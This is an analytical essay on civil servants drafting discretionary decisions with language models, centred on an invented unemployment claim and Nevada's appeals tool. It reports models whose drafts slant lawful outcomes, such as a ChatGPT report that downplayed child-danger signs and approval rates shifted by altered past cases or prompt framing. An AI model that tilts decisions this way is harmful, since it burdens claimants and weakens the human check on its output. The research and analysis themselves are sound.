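# What happens to administrative discretion when civil servants draft decisions with language models

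## What administrative discretion is and how language models enter the paperwork

Administrative discretion is the freedom the law gives a public official to choose between two or more lawful outcomes. Legislatures cannot foresee every case, so they settle some points in the rules and leave the rest to the official handling the case. An official in a benefits agency uses discretion to decide whether somebody had a good enough reason to quit a job. A planner uses it to choose what conditions to attach to a building permit, and an inspector uses it to let a first breach go with a warning. Agencies call these officials caseworkers, referees, inspectors or planners. Here, "case officer" covers all of them.

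Some case officers now write with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model summarizes the file or produces a draft, which the officer may edit and sign as all or part of the decision. The officer formally keeps the power to decide, since a human still signs. But a decision contains many small choices, and when the model writes first, its text can settle some of them before the officer starts reading.

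### An invented claim

Suppose a warehouse packer resigns and applies for unemployment benefit. The rules in this invented scheme require 26 weeks of work in the past year and an application within 28 days. A claimant who left a job "without good cause" loses between one and thirteen weeks of benefit. The packer worked 40 weeks and applied on day nine. Her employer had moved her to night shifts. She says she had nobody to look after her son at night, and that she twice asked her supervisor for day work. On its form, the employer gives "personal reasons" for the resignation and says she never asked for day work.

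The rules fix the weeks and the deadline, which no officer may waive, but leave the rest open. The officer has to judge whether she asked for day work. If she did, the officer has to apply a vague standard and decide whether losing night-time childcare amounts to good cause. The rules do not settle this, and two careful officers could lawfully disagree. If the officer finds no good cause, the officer still has to choose a remedy, from one week to thirteen.

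Lawyers disagree about whether all these choices count as discretion. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) distinguishes the preconditions for using a power from the consequences of using it. In its example, a health authority must act when it finds a fruit vendor with rotten fruit. Deciding whether the fruit is "rotten" concerns the preconditions, and choosing between a fine, a closure and a notice in the local paper concerns the consequences. German law readily accepts discretion over consequences but allows it over preconditions only in specific cases, and in Spain the debate continues over whether a vague precondition has only one right answer. On the strictest view, the packer either asked her supervisor or did not, so the officer has no choice to make. In practice, the evidence lets the officer believe either account, so fact-finding should be included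 when asking what a draft can influence.

If the packer loses, the kind of review she gets depends on how she challenges the decision. In a merits appeal, a new body, often a tribunal, considers the claim afresh and can replace the officer's decision with its own. It can believe her about the supervisor, or cut thirteen weeks to two. Judicial review is narrower, because a court decides whether the decision was lawful and does not remake it. Covilla describes courts in the EU and the United States as looking for manifest error rather than substituting their own judgment. A merits appeal could therefore overturn a harsh but lawful thirteen weeks that judicial review had left in place.

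### From the front desk to the system designer

One packer's claim is a small matter, but an agency decides thousands like it. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of how such decisions add up. It mainly argues that police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other low-ranking staff who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out, in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers." If most officers in a benefits agency treat childcare as a weak excuse, the agency has a policy on childcare, even if no one wrote it down.

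More rules do not necessarily remove discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that workers could apply only the basic ones consistently and had to be selective about the rest. Many situations are too complicated for a set procedure, and the public wants compassion for unusual circumstances as well as impartiality. Staff also find ways around rules that they think are wrong. US veterans' hospitals once could not treat outpatients, except for those awaiting admission. Doctors seem to have used their discretion to list patients as awaiting admission when they never expected to admit them. When one hospital began to allow outpatient care openly, the pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new program.

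Caseload is the part of this account most relevant to drafting tools. Officers with too many files and too little time develop shortcuts, which become routine. A ready-made draft is also a shortcut, but someone outside the front office built it, and every officer gets the same one.

Computers began to take discretion away from front-line officials decades before language models. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe this change at two Dutch agencies. At the one that awarded student grants, officials at first knew many of the students and had enormous leeway. They estimated shopkeepers' incomes, and they gave girls less than boys because they assumed girls could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at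 first to store information and print decisions. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardize the step before it. By the early 1980s the officials mostly just accepted or rejected what the computer proposed, although they remained formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer who stopped a driver could once give a warning instead of a fine, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, a camera and a central collection agency produced a fixed penalty, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

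Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned statutes into decision trees and had to settle what the vague terms meant. A mistake in their interpretation could affect everyone at once. An administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student-grant software. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to this thesis, adds data analysts to the list of people who gained discretion, and reports that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. It also cites Dutch research that conflicts with the original thesis, which found that front-line staff kept room for interpretation and that the technology concealed their discretion instead of moving it. Officials who enter information into a system can often still influence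 its output through what they enter.

Bovens and Zouridis identified a natural limit to the older wave of automation. Law translates easily into code when it has an if/then structure, but not when it only lists interests for an official to weigh. A programmer could therefore automate the packer's 28-day deadline but had to leave "good cause" to a person.

Language models go beyond that limit. A rules engine applies conditions that somebody wrote in advance, and a risk score reduces the case to a number, so an official using either one still has to supply the argument for any choice the rules leave open. A language model composes text by predicting likely words from patterns in a vast body of earlier writing, and it gives the official the argument itself, in finished prose that could pass for their own. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public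 Administration*, criticize classifications that blur this difference by putting systems that produce a risk score and systems that produce several paragraphs of text in the same category, as systems that "suggest."

### From file to signature

Agencies build drafting tools in different ways, and few descriptions of them are complete. A full description would cover seven steps, the first five of which happen before the case officer sees anything.

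1. *Source record.* This is the original evidence: the packer's claim form, the employer's form, a recorded phone interview, perhaps a letter from a childminder. Someone has to choose which documents go into the tool, and software has to turn scans and speech into text. If the childminder's letter sits in a different mailbox, or the transcript garbles the date on which the packer says she spoke to her supervisor, nothing later in the process will restore it.

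2. *Retrieval.* A search program takes terms from the file, ranks passages from a store of statutes, guidance and past rulings, and adds the top few to the model's input. The agency or its vendor has chosen what the store contains, how the search ranks it and how many passages get through. An internal guidance note on "personal reasons" and a tribunal ruling on childcare might both be relevant to the packer. If only the guidance note gets through, the draft will probably argue from the guidance note.

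3. *System prompt.* These are the standing instructions that an agency or vendor gives the model before any case is entered. Most are dull: use the template, write plainly, keep the reasons under 300 words. But a line telling the model to treat a resignation as lacking good cause unless the record shows otherwise puts the burden of proof on the claimant, and it does so in every case. Whoever writes that line holds the power that Bovens and Zouridis found among system designers, except that the designer now works in ordinary English and can change the policy in a minute.

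4. *Summary.* The model condenses the record, as one of the UK Home Office's tools does with asylum interviews. A summary has to omit things. It also has framing, the emphasis, order and wording through which a text presents the same facts. "Resigned after a change of shift" and "resigned after losing her childcare" are both true of the packer, and they point toward different answers.

5. *Draft.* In one design a person or a separate program fixes the outcome and the model writes the reasons for it. In another the model writes the whole decision, as with Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals, and the outcome arrives along with the prose. The second design can cover every open point in the packer's case: whom to believe, what counts as good cause and how many weeks to impose. Where neither the law nor the instructions settle a point, the model still writes something, and that something is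 its default. A model or its filter may also decline to produce part of the text, which is a refusal. Even chance plays a part. A setting called temperature governs how often the model picks less likely words, so two runs on the same file can come out differently.

6. *Edit.* Now the officer reads. All the legal freedom is still there, and the officer can change the outcome, rewrite the reasons or throw the draft away. The work is different, though. It consists of checking an answer instead of forming one, and how good the check is depends on whether the officer opens the source record or only the summary.

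7. *Signature.* The officer signs and the agency issues the decision. Unless the agency has kept the prompt, the retrieved passages and the first draft, the file now contains one text under one name.

When an officer pastes a file into a public chatbot, no agency has set up the retrieval or written the instructions, and the officer decides what to paste. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a case from Victoria, Australia, in which a child protection officer with no AI training used ChatGPT to help with a court report. The officer gave it confidential details about the family and did not notice that its text played down signs of danger.

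### How many officials use these tools

Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43 percent of US public-sector employees polled by Gallup used AI at work at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023. Twenty-one percent used it several times a week or daily. The 43 percent figure has probably risen since. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, which covers public and private employees together, stood at 53 percent in August 2026, and the two sectors were two points apart at the end of 2025.

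Other surveys report much higher and lower figures than that, mostly because they ask different people. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, published a poll with sponsorship from Google in which over 70 percent of 3,335 public servants in ten countries said they used AI. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that 51 percent of public workers starting courses with the training provider InnovateUS had never used generative AI. That figure comes from more than 106,000 responses, but people who sign up for a course are not a random sample of officials. The British civil service asked about benefit instead of use. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27 percent of nearly 344,000 respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 22 percent at the tax and benefits departments, which handle individual cases in bulk.

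None of these figures measures the share of decisions that began as a model's draft, and nobody appears to have counted. A 2025 Hoover Institution survey of just over a thousand civil servants in twelve US states comes closest to a breakdown by job. One in four used generative AI for work, and drafting and editing were among the first uses to spread. But the rate ranged from zero to 13 percent among social workers, law enforcement, corrections officers and the judiciary. Those jobs involve a lot of discretion, so the overall rates probably overstate how often a model contributed to a decision about a person, at least in 2025. That could change quickly. In New Zealand's annual survey of its agencies, published by Digital.govt.nz, the number of AI use cases more than doubled in 2026 for the second year running, and generative AI was the most common type.

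Official counts may also miss the officers who use a chatbot on their own initiative. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, compares two surveys. In October 2023, mayors reported that 2 percent of cities were using AI, and in September 2024, more than half of senior government workers said they used it regularly. The gap partly reflects a year's growth and the difference between cities and government as a whole, but the institute also sees it as evidence of a divide between the tools agencies approve and what staff do day to day. In the Hoover Institution survey, 51 percent of respondents did not know whether their organization had a policy on generative AI.

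## When a draft shapes the decision it is meant to record

A written decision should record a judgment that an official has already made. When a model writes first, the text exists before the judgment does. The concern about drafting tools rests on a short argument:

1. The officer reads the draft before settling the open points in the case.
2. Signing the draft takes less work than returning to the source record and rebuilding the case.
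3. Officers are short of time.
4. Some officers will therefore sign outcomes that they would not have reached alone.

The argument holds even when officers are diligent and drafts are sound. Suppose the packer's officer, working alone, would have found no good cause and imposed a four-week penalty. The draft instead has an eight-week penalty with tidy reasons, and the officer signs it. Both penalties are lawful, so nobody has made an error that a court would recognize, but the packer has lost four more weeks of benefit because the officer accepted the draft's default.

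Much depends on the claim that accepting a draft takes less effort than rejecting it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains that an officer who accepts a draft only has to sign it, while one who rejects it must go back to the original documents, work out an answer and write it up. A thorough check repeats most of the work that the agency bought the tool to avoid. Fluent prose also makes checking feel less necessary, because readers tend to take polish as a sign of accuracy.

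Niu also argues that blame discourages officers from overriding the tool. An officer who overrides it and gets the case wrong takes full responsibility, while one who followed it can point to its good record. That is plausible, but Niu also describes the signing officer as a "moral crumple zone," Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a machine fails. Officers who expect to be blamed for the tool's mistakes could be more likely to look for them.

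### A precedent from the Ming court

Niu's historical model is the imperial court of Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He then faced more reports and petitions than one person could handle. A body of secretaries, the Grand Secretariat, read each document first and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the slip or write a different answer, which he did in vermilion ink. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history on the result: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves."

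The parallel shows how someone can keep a formal power but stop exercising it. It does not prove that the slips changed the emperor's mind, because secretaries who wanted to keep their posts had good reason to propose what he already wanted. He could have approved their slips constantly in either case. Agencies face the same problem when they count how often officers accept drafts, since a high rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. The emperor also ruled on distant provinces he could not see, whereas some case officers question claimants in person.

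In a statistical comparison of countries between 2016 and 2024, Niu finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state is more capable and more digitized, after allowing for growth in the AI sector. This finding concerns whether failures become public, so it does not show whether officials follow drafts.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has built an AI tool for unemployment benefit appeals that fits the argument closely. When someone appeals a decision, an official called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written decision within 30 days. During the pandemic, new claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, and more than 40,000 appeals piled up, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began working with Google in September 2023,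 and in August 2024 a state board approved a contract that Fortune (2024) put at $1 million.

Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a system in which a model receives the hearing transcript and case documents, and retrieves material from Nevada unemployment law and past appeals. The model then writes an analysis and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. If the referee agrees, they sign and issue the document; otherwise, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

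Accounts conflict on when the tool went live. The Nevada Independent (2025) reported that the department had started using it in 2024. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty in May 2025 that work that once took a referee hours "now takes five minutes." Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, claimed that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent and "significantly improved" consistency. The entry gives no figures for accuracy or for how often referees changed a draft.

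In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still a few weeks away because the tool had not been accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought." The projected cost had reached $2.6 million, of which the department had spent about $1.1 million. Since the tool had not yet launched, the earlier reports and their 75 percent figure may describe trials rather than routine work.

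In September, Lyle (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* that the department had begun using the tool for appeals. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. On August 27, a legislative committee approved her request to draft a bill for the session that opens in February 2027. The bill would require transparency about government AI and seek to prevent bias in automated decisions. The committee's chair, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during the appeal, though that complaint may concern other parts of the process.

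### Who judges first, and what the minutes buy

Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees can check a draft quickly because "they participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for." This is a good argument against the claim that the draft comes before the judgment, since a referee who has watched a witness answer questions probably has a view of that witness before a model writes anything. On credibility, Nevada's referees are therefore better protected from the draft's influence than an officer who decides on paper, such as the one in the packer's case.

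The protection covers only part of the decision. A referee can leave a hearing believing the packer but still undecided about whether losing childcare amounts to good cause, and the draft then supplies an answer. The draft also states the findings of fact, and a referee who reads them days later may find it hard to separate them from their own memory of the hearing.

Agencies can change this order, for example by making officers enter a provisional outcome before they see the draft. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and found 17 ways of dividing the roles between person and model. When they tried different divisions on clinical cases, the choice could change the model's output, so putting the draft first is a design decision with consequences.

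In Nevada, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours without the tool. With it, The Nevada Independent reported, the draft takes five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. By this rough estimate, a three-hour ruling would take at least 80 percent less time, but a ten-minute ruling would take longer.

Nearly all the savings therefore come from long cases, which have the most witnesses and documents and take the longest to check. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who reviews it for 30 minutes can read only part of it. His own estimate of the checking time in 2025 was three to five minutes.

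Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the hoped-for saving "only happens if the review is very cursory." This slightly overstates the problem, because a tool can save some of the time a referee spends typing, formatting and looking up statutes without making the review of the evidence less careful. Shah is right about any further saving. A referee who used to reread the transcript to write the decision no longer needs to open it, and that rereading was also a check.

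The claim about time pressure holds for front-line work in general, as Lipsky's account of caseloads suggests, but it fits Nevada less well. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported more than 10,000 outstanding appeals earlier in 2024, and Sewell told Gizmodo that September that staff had already brought the backlog below 5,000. Referees cleared most of the backlog before the tool was in regular use.

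However, the tool itself can create pressure. Once a department has promised faster decisions, review time becomes the obvious thing to cut. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, predicts that a referee who often rejects drafts will become "the bottleneck" and know it. That is a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence from Nevada's referees.

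### What 90 percent correct means

The contract required a 90 percent success rate, and Sewell said the state wanted the true rate to be a bit higher. A draft counted as correct if state workers judged it correct. This test is sound for filing deadlines, because workers can look up the date, but weak for good cause, because the law allows more than one answer. A worker who marks a good-cause draft "correct" has found only that it is acceptable or that it matches local habit.

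It also matters whether workers write down their own answer before they see the draft. If they read the draft first, the score includes its influence on them, so agreement doesn't show that they would have reached the same answer on their own.

Even where each case has one right answer, the 90 percent figure is not enough to show whether the tool helps. If 90 percent of the drafts for 1,000 appeals are right, 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch and correct 60 percent of those, they sign the other 40, and the final error rate is 4 percent.

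To generalize, let *a* be the share of drafts that are right and *c* the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. The share of wrong decisions is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). Let *e* be the share of cases that referees get wrong when they work without the tool. The tool leaves the error rate unchanged when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) = *e*, which gives *c* = 1 − *e* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose 90 percent of drafts are right and referees working without drafts err in a share *e* of cases. Referees who use the drafts must then catch a share 1 − 10*e* of the bad ones to be as accurate as they would be on their own. If they err in 4 percent of cases on their own, they must catch 60 percent of the bad drafts just to match that rate.

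| Referees' own error rate | Catch rate needed if 90% of drafts are right | Catch rate needed if 95% of drafts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 80% |
| 2% | 80% | 60% |
| 4% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is a fair point in the tool's favor. If referees working alone get one case in ten wrong, drafts that are right 90 percent of the time do not reduce accuracy, even if everybody signs them unread. But if referees get only one in a hundred wrong, whoever reviews those drafts has to be very alert to keep accuracy from falling. Whether 90 percent is a demanding target therefore depends on the referees' own error rate.

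The formula leaves out the good drafts that reviewers sometimes spoil. If they wrongly change 1 percent of the 900 correct drafts, nine more decisions go wrong, and reviewers whose own error rate is 4 percent must then catch 69 percent of the bad drafts to break even. The formula also leaves out the effect that accuracy can have on vigilance. Niu cites research on automation in which operators watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. If better software raises accuracy from 90 to 95 percent but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 60 to 20 percent, they still sign 40 wrong decisions.

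A tool also tends to repeat the same error across cases. Referees working alone make different mistakes, which affect different people. When software overlooks one kind of document, as Nevada's did in testing, the mistake can affect every claimant who relies on that kind of document.

A more accurate model will write fewer wrong drafts, but it can still shift the choices that the law leaves open. In 2024 critics of the Nevada plan could point to a test by Yale and Stanford researchers, described by Gizmodo, in which legal research tools gave wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but counting errors doesn't measure shifts in lawful choices. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 claimants lose under the packer's invented rules. Officers working alone would have imposed five weeks on average, and after reading drafts they impose six. Together the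 claimants lose 300 more weeks of benefit, though none of the decisions contains an error.

### How people treat machine advice

Driscoll calls automation bias one of the best-documented findings in its field and says that researchers have studied it in government specifically. The Dutch evidence suggests otherwise. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) note that the classic findings come from fields such as aviation and healthcare, and they test whether the bias also appears in public administration. They gave participants a prediction along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent one came from a human expert. Automation bias would mean that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

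The experiment found no automation bias in any of its three runs. One tested 605 Dutch citizens in a setting where citizens can act as decision-makers, another tested 904 more citizens, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants.

The two later studies also tested selective adherence by varying the ethnic background of the person under assessment. The 904 citizens followed advice more often when it fitted a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that timing explains the difference. They surveyed the civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. If they are right, the result may not last as memories of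 the scandal fade.

These results weaken the claim that officials trust machines more than people, but they do less to weaken the argument about drafts. The experiments measured the difference between responses to two sources of advice, so if participants had followed bad advice from both equally often, the result would still have been "no automation bias." A draft can shape a decision even if the officer relies on it no more than on one from a trusted colleague.

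Where selective adherence does occur, it would make officers more likely to catch some mistakes than others. An officer who already thinks childcare is a poor excuse will sign a draft that rejects the packer's claim but closely check one that accepts it. Even with an overall catch rate of 60 percent, officers could then be catching 80 percent of the mistakes that favor claimants and only 40 percent of those that hurt them.

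An American experiment comes closer to testing discretion because its participants had no right answer to find. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study, published in 2022. Kube and colleagues recruited 458 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to act as officials who allocate housing. Each participant saw ten pairs of homeless households and chose which household in each pair should get longer-term housing with support. Some saw only the households' details and requests. Others also saw a computer's estimate (low, medium or high) of the risk that each household would become homeless again within two years.

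Some participants prioritized households at higher risk, while others prioritized those more likely to stay housed. Seeing the risk scores nudged undecided people toward the second priority and made everyone's existing style more pronounced. Either priority is defensible, so the scores influenced a choice of values without causing errors that a reviewer would mark. However, the participants were members of the public, and a three-level score gives them much less to rely on than a page of reasons.

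The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, found that a model can also help people overcome a misleading first impression. BIT recruited 3,793 British and American adults in August 2025 for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One test measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Participants saw a figure that they knew was random, 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest, and said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below it. They then gave their own estimate of the number, which is actually about 9,900.

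The higher anchor raised the median estimate by 24,000 among people without a model, but by only 2,000 among people who had to consult one before answering. But only 70 percent of those who had to consult a model finished, compared with 94 percent of those without one, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

This is encouraging for using a model as a second opinion, but less so for using one to write drafts, because in casework the draft itself supplies the first number the civil servant sees. In another BIT test, a magazine publisher's price list included a "decoy," a bad offer that makes a similar, better one look attractive. The decoy had no effect on people without a model but did influence people who had to consult one, apparently because the model's advice was muddled. When BIT took the model away and posed similar problems, the groups no longer differed. The simplest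 reading is that people moved toward the model's advice, whether good or bad, but that it did not change how they reasoned afterwards.

### The freedom to rewrite

Defenders of drafting tools reply that the official remains free to change every word. Nevada DETR's main argument is that referees keep "full authority and accountability" for each decision. There is evidence to support this reply. Pokharel and colleagues note that child welfare workers have rejected computer recommendations that did not fit the family in front of them, even when their employers pressed them to conform. Officials also signed other people's drafts long before these tools existed, as judges do with their clerks' drafts and ministers with their civil servants'. Overloaded officers take shortcuts even when they work without a draft, and a draft that included a forgotten ruling on childcare might lead an officer to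 consider more than before.

A draft can shape outcomes across many cases even when officers are free to change it in each one. Each of 300 officers could truthfully say that nothing stopped them from changing the number of weeks in a penalty, and the average penalty could still have risen by a week. Niu compares a draft to a preselected option because defaults influence people who are free to choose otherwise. Whether the signature makes the decision legally the officer's own is a separate question.

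Procedure can also make the freedom easier or harder to use. In Nevada's design, only disagreement sets off an investigation. This is sensible quality control, since it helps engineers find faults, but a referee with a full list of hearings may see it as a reason to accept a doubtful draft. The department could remove the imbalance by also investigating a random sample of agreements. Nevada DETR says that referees' decisions and feedback are used to refine the tool, and a draft that a referee signed without much thought would count there as a success. The random sample would help with this problem too.

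Officials' freedom to rewrite a draft also depends on their skill at doing so, which may fade. Skip Daly, a state senator, described his worry to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Researchers have often neglected this possibility. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 addressed how people's behavior changes with continued use.

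Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's effect into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time, compared with never using it. The habituation effect is the further change when that person has used it on every earlier case. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between an agency that always uses the tool and one that never does.

Suppose Nevada's referees make 40 errors per 1,000 cases without the tool, and the tool gets 100 of every 1,000 drafts wrong. In their first week with it, they catch 80 percent of the wrong drafts and sign the other 20, so the immediate effect is 20 fewer errors. A year later they catch only half and sign 50, so habituation has added 30 errors. The global effect is ten more errors than without the tool, though a short pilot would have shown the error rate halved. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which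 measures how people perform when they lose a tool they have grown used to. If referees who have not written a decision from scratch in a year now do it badly, they are less able to discard a draft and write a sound decision themselves.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating these effects by staggering the dates on which people get and lose the tool, while some people have it throughout and others never do. An agency could do this with its own case officers on closed cases, planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many of those drafts the officers sign. For choices such as the packer's penalty, where there is no error to plant, it would also have to compare the average number of weeks with and without the draft.

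## What a model supplies when the law leaves the choice open

An agency that compared penalties set with and without drafts might find that the average had risen from five weeks to six. It would still have to work out why. The rules that apply to the packer allow anything from one week to thirteen, and the tool's instructions may not cover length at all, but the model has to put some number in the draft.

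### Defaults, errors and policies

A model's answer on a point counts as a default only if the law permits at least two answers and the instructions don't specify which one to give. The same words can therefore be a default in one agency but not in another.

Suppose the packer's draft imposes an eight-week penalty. If the law capped her penalty at six weeks, eight would be an error. If the head of the agency had told officers to start at eight weeks when someone resigns over a change of shift, it would be a policy, because someone with authority chose it. The invented rules have no such cap, and nobody has issued guidance on length, so the eight-week penalty is a default.

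Checking a draft against the law can reveal errors, but not a model's default, which is lawful. An agency can defend or change a policy because it knows who made it, but nobody has to answer for a default. The default also often varies between runs. Because temperature adds randomness to the model's output, the same file might produce eight weeks in seven runs out of ten and five weeks in the other three. An officer who sees only one draft cannot tell that another run might have given a different period.

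Some instructions fall between a default and a policy. Suppose an engineer at the vendor, tired of the tool producing different numbers, adds a line telling it to start at eight weeks. The number is no longer strictly a default, because the draft now follows an instruction, but it isn't a policy either, because the engineer has no authority over benefits. Nothing has changed for the packer. The agency could adopt the line as its own policy, though if the policy were so rigid that officers stopped considering individual cases, it might amount to fettering their discretion.

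### Who can set a default

Developers set a model's initial defaults when they train it. They choose the text it learns from and the answers they reward, usually without considering uses such as deciding unemployment benefit claims. A vendor then picks a model, adds instructions and sets the temperature. Some governments do this work themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes Redbox, which the UK government built around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GovGPT, which the Swiss government built on Meta's Llama. A government that builds its own tool controls the instructions, but it still starts with the defaults that the developer's training produced.

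The agency influences the model's defaults through the system prompt and through the past cases that its search program adds to the file. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such cases in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote requests under nine paraphrased policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. They kept 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Three people judged 40 of these, and for 35 the written policy did not directly decide the answer. Most of the requests went to companies, but the policies left the same kind of gap that "good cause" leaves.

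In one of the 65 requests, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. When the model saw only the request, it approved it in three of six runs. It approved none of the six when it also saw three similar cases marked as denied, and all six when the researchers changed the marks on those cases to "approve." Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions in this way raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points.

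Instructions only partly corrected this. The effect fell from 39 points to 22 when the model was warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome. It fell only to 29 when the model was told not to rely on past decisions at all. An agency therefore cannot assume that a sensible instruction in its system prompt will work.

The past cases still influenced the models when the recorded decisions were removed. The six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request when shown cases whose facts clearly called for approval than when shown cases whose facts called for denial. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with a guest having no running water. A benefits agency could get the same result by filling its store of past cases with successful claimants who had quit to care for a dying relative.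 The packer's childcare problem may look slight compared with theirs.

The case officer's request can also bias the answer. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, ran small tests with prompts like those it expected officials to write. In one, a policy analyst wanted help replying to the offices of two German politicians about AI regulation. The model's reply to the Social Democrat's office stated that the evidence better supported strong rules, and its reply to the Christian Democrat's office stated the reverse, each with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed opposite worries, which could have caused it.

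In another of its tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when an otherwise identical prompt credited it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Similar changes often had no effect, so these examples show only that the content of a request can affect the answer, not how often it does. An officer who asks why the packer lacked good cause, instead of whether she had it, could still get a draft that leans toward finding she lacked it.

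A default can change even when nobody at the agency changes the tool, because the vendor may replace the model. In tests by Yao and colleagues, recorded decisions moved Claude Haiku 5.5 by 28 points, but the researchers detected no such effect on the larger Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Luna moved by 23 points, while the larger GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded decisions. An agency that switched models within one product family could therefore get different outcomes in close cases, even with the same prompt.

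Larger models also need checking. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human consensus in 95 percent of decisions when it saw no past cases, but its agreement fell by 15 points when a search program supplied similar cases with the right decisions attached. The researchers recommend a new test whenever the model changes. They wrote the past cases themselves, most of them as near-copies of the new requests, so the effects may be smaller with an agency's real files. Even without the near-copies of each request, reversing every recorded decision shifted DeepSeek's results by 16 points.

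### Homeless households in St. Louis

The fullest test of a model's defaults on real public records comes from St. Louis. Pokharel and colleagues first gave eight models the ten pairs of homeless households that Kube's participants had judged. The prompt described the two available services, scarce transitional housing and an emergency shelter, but included no principle for choosing between the households.

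Each model chose between the two households in each pair ten times under four conditions. In three of them, it received the households' details, an estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, or both. In the fourth, it received the details and had to predict the risk itself before choosing. Each model's score was the share of its choices that gave the housing to the lower-risk household, so a score of 0 meant that it always chose the household at higher risk.

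When the models saw only details about the households, they usually repeated their answer if shown the same pair again, but they gave the housing to the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk household in others. Kube's human participants had done much the same. When the models saw only the risk estimates, they all became highly consistent. Seven favored the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a score of 6, nearly always favored the higher-risk one. Making a prediction first changed little. When the models saw both the details and the estimates, all but one moved toward the position they had taken on the estimates alone.

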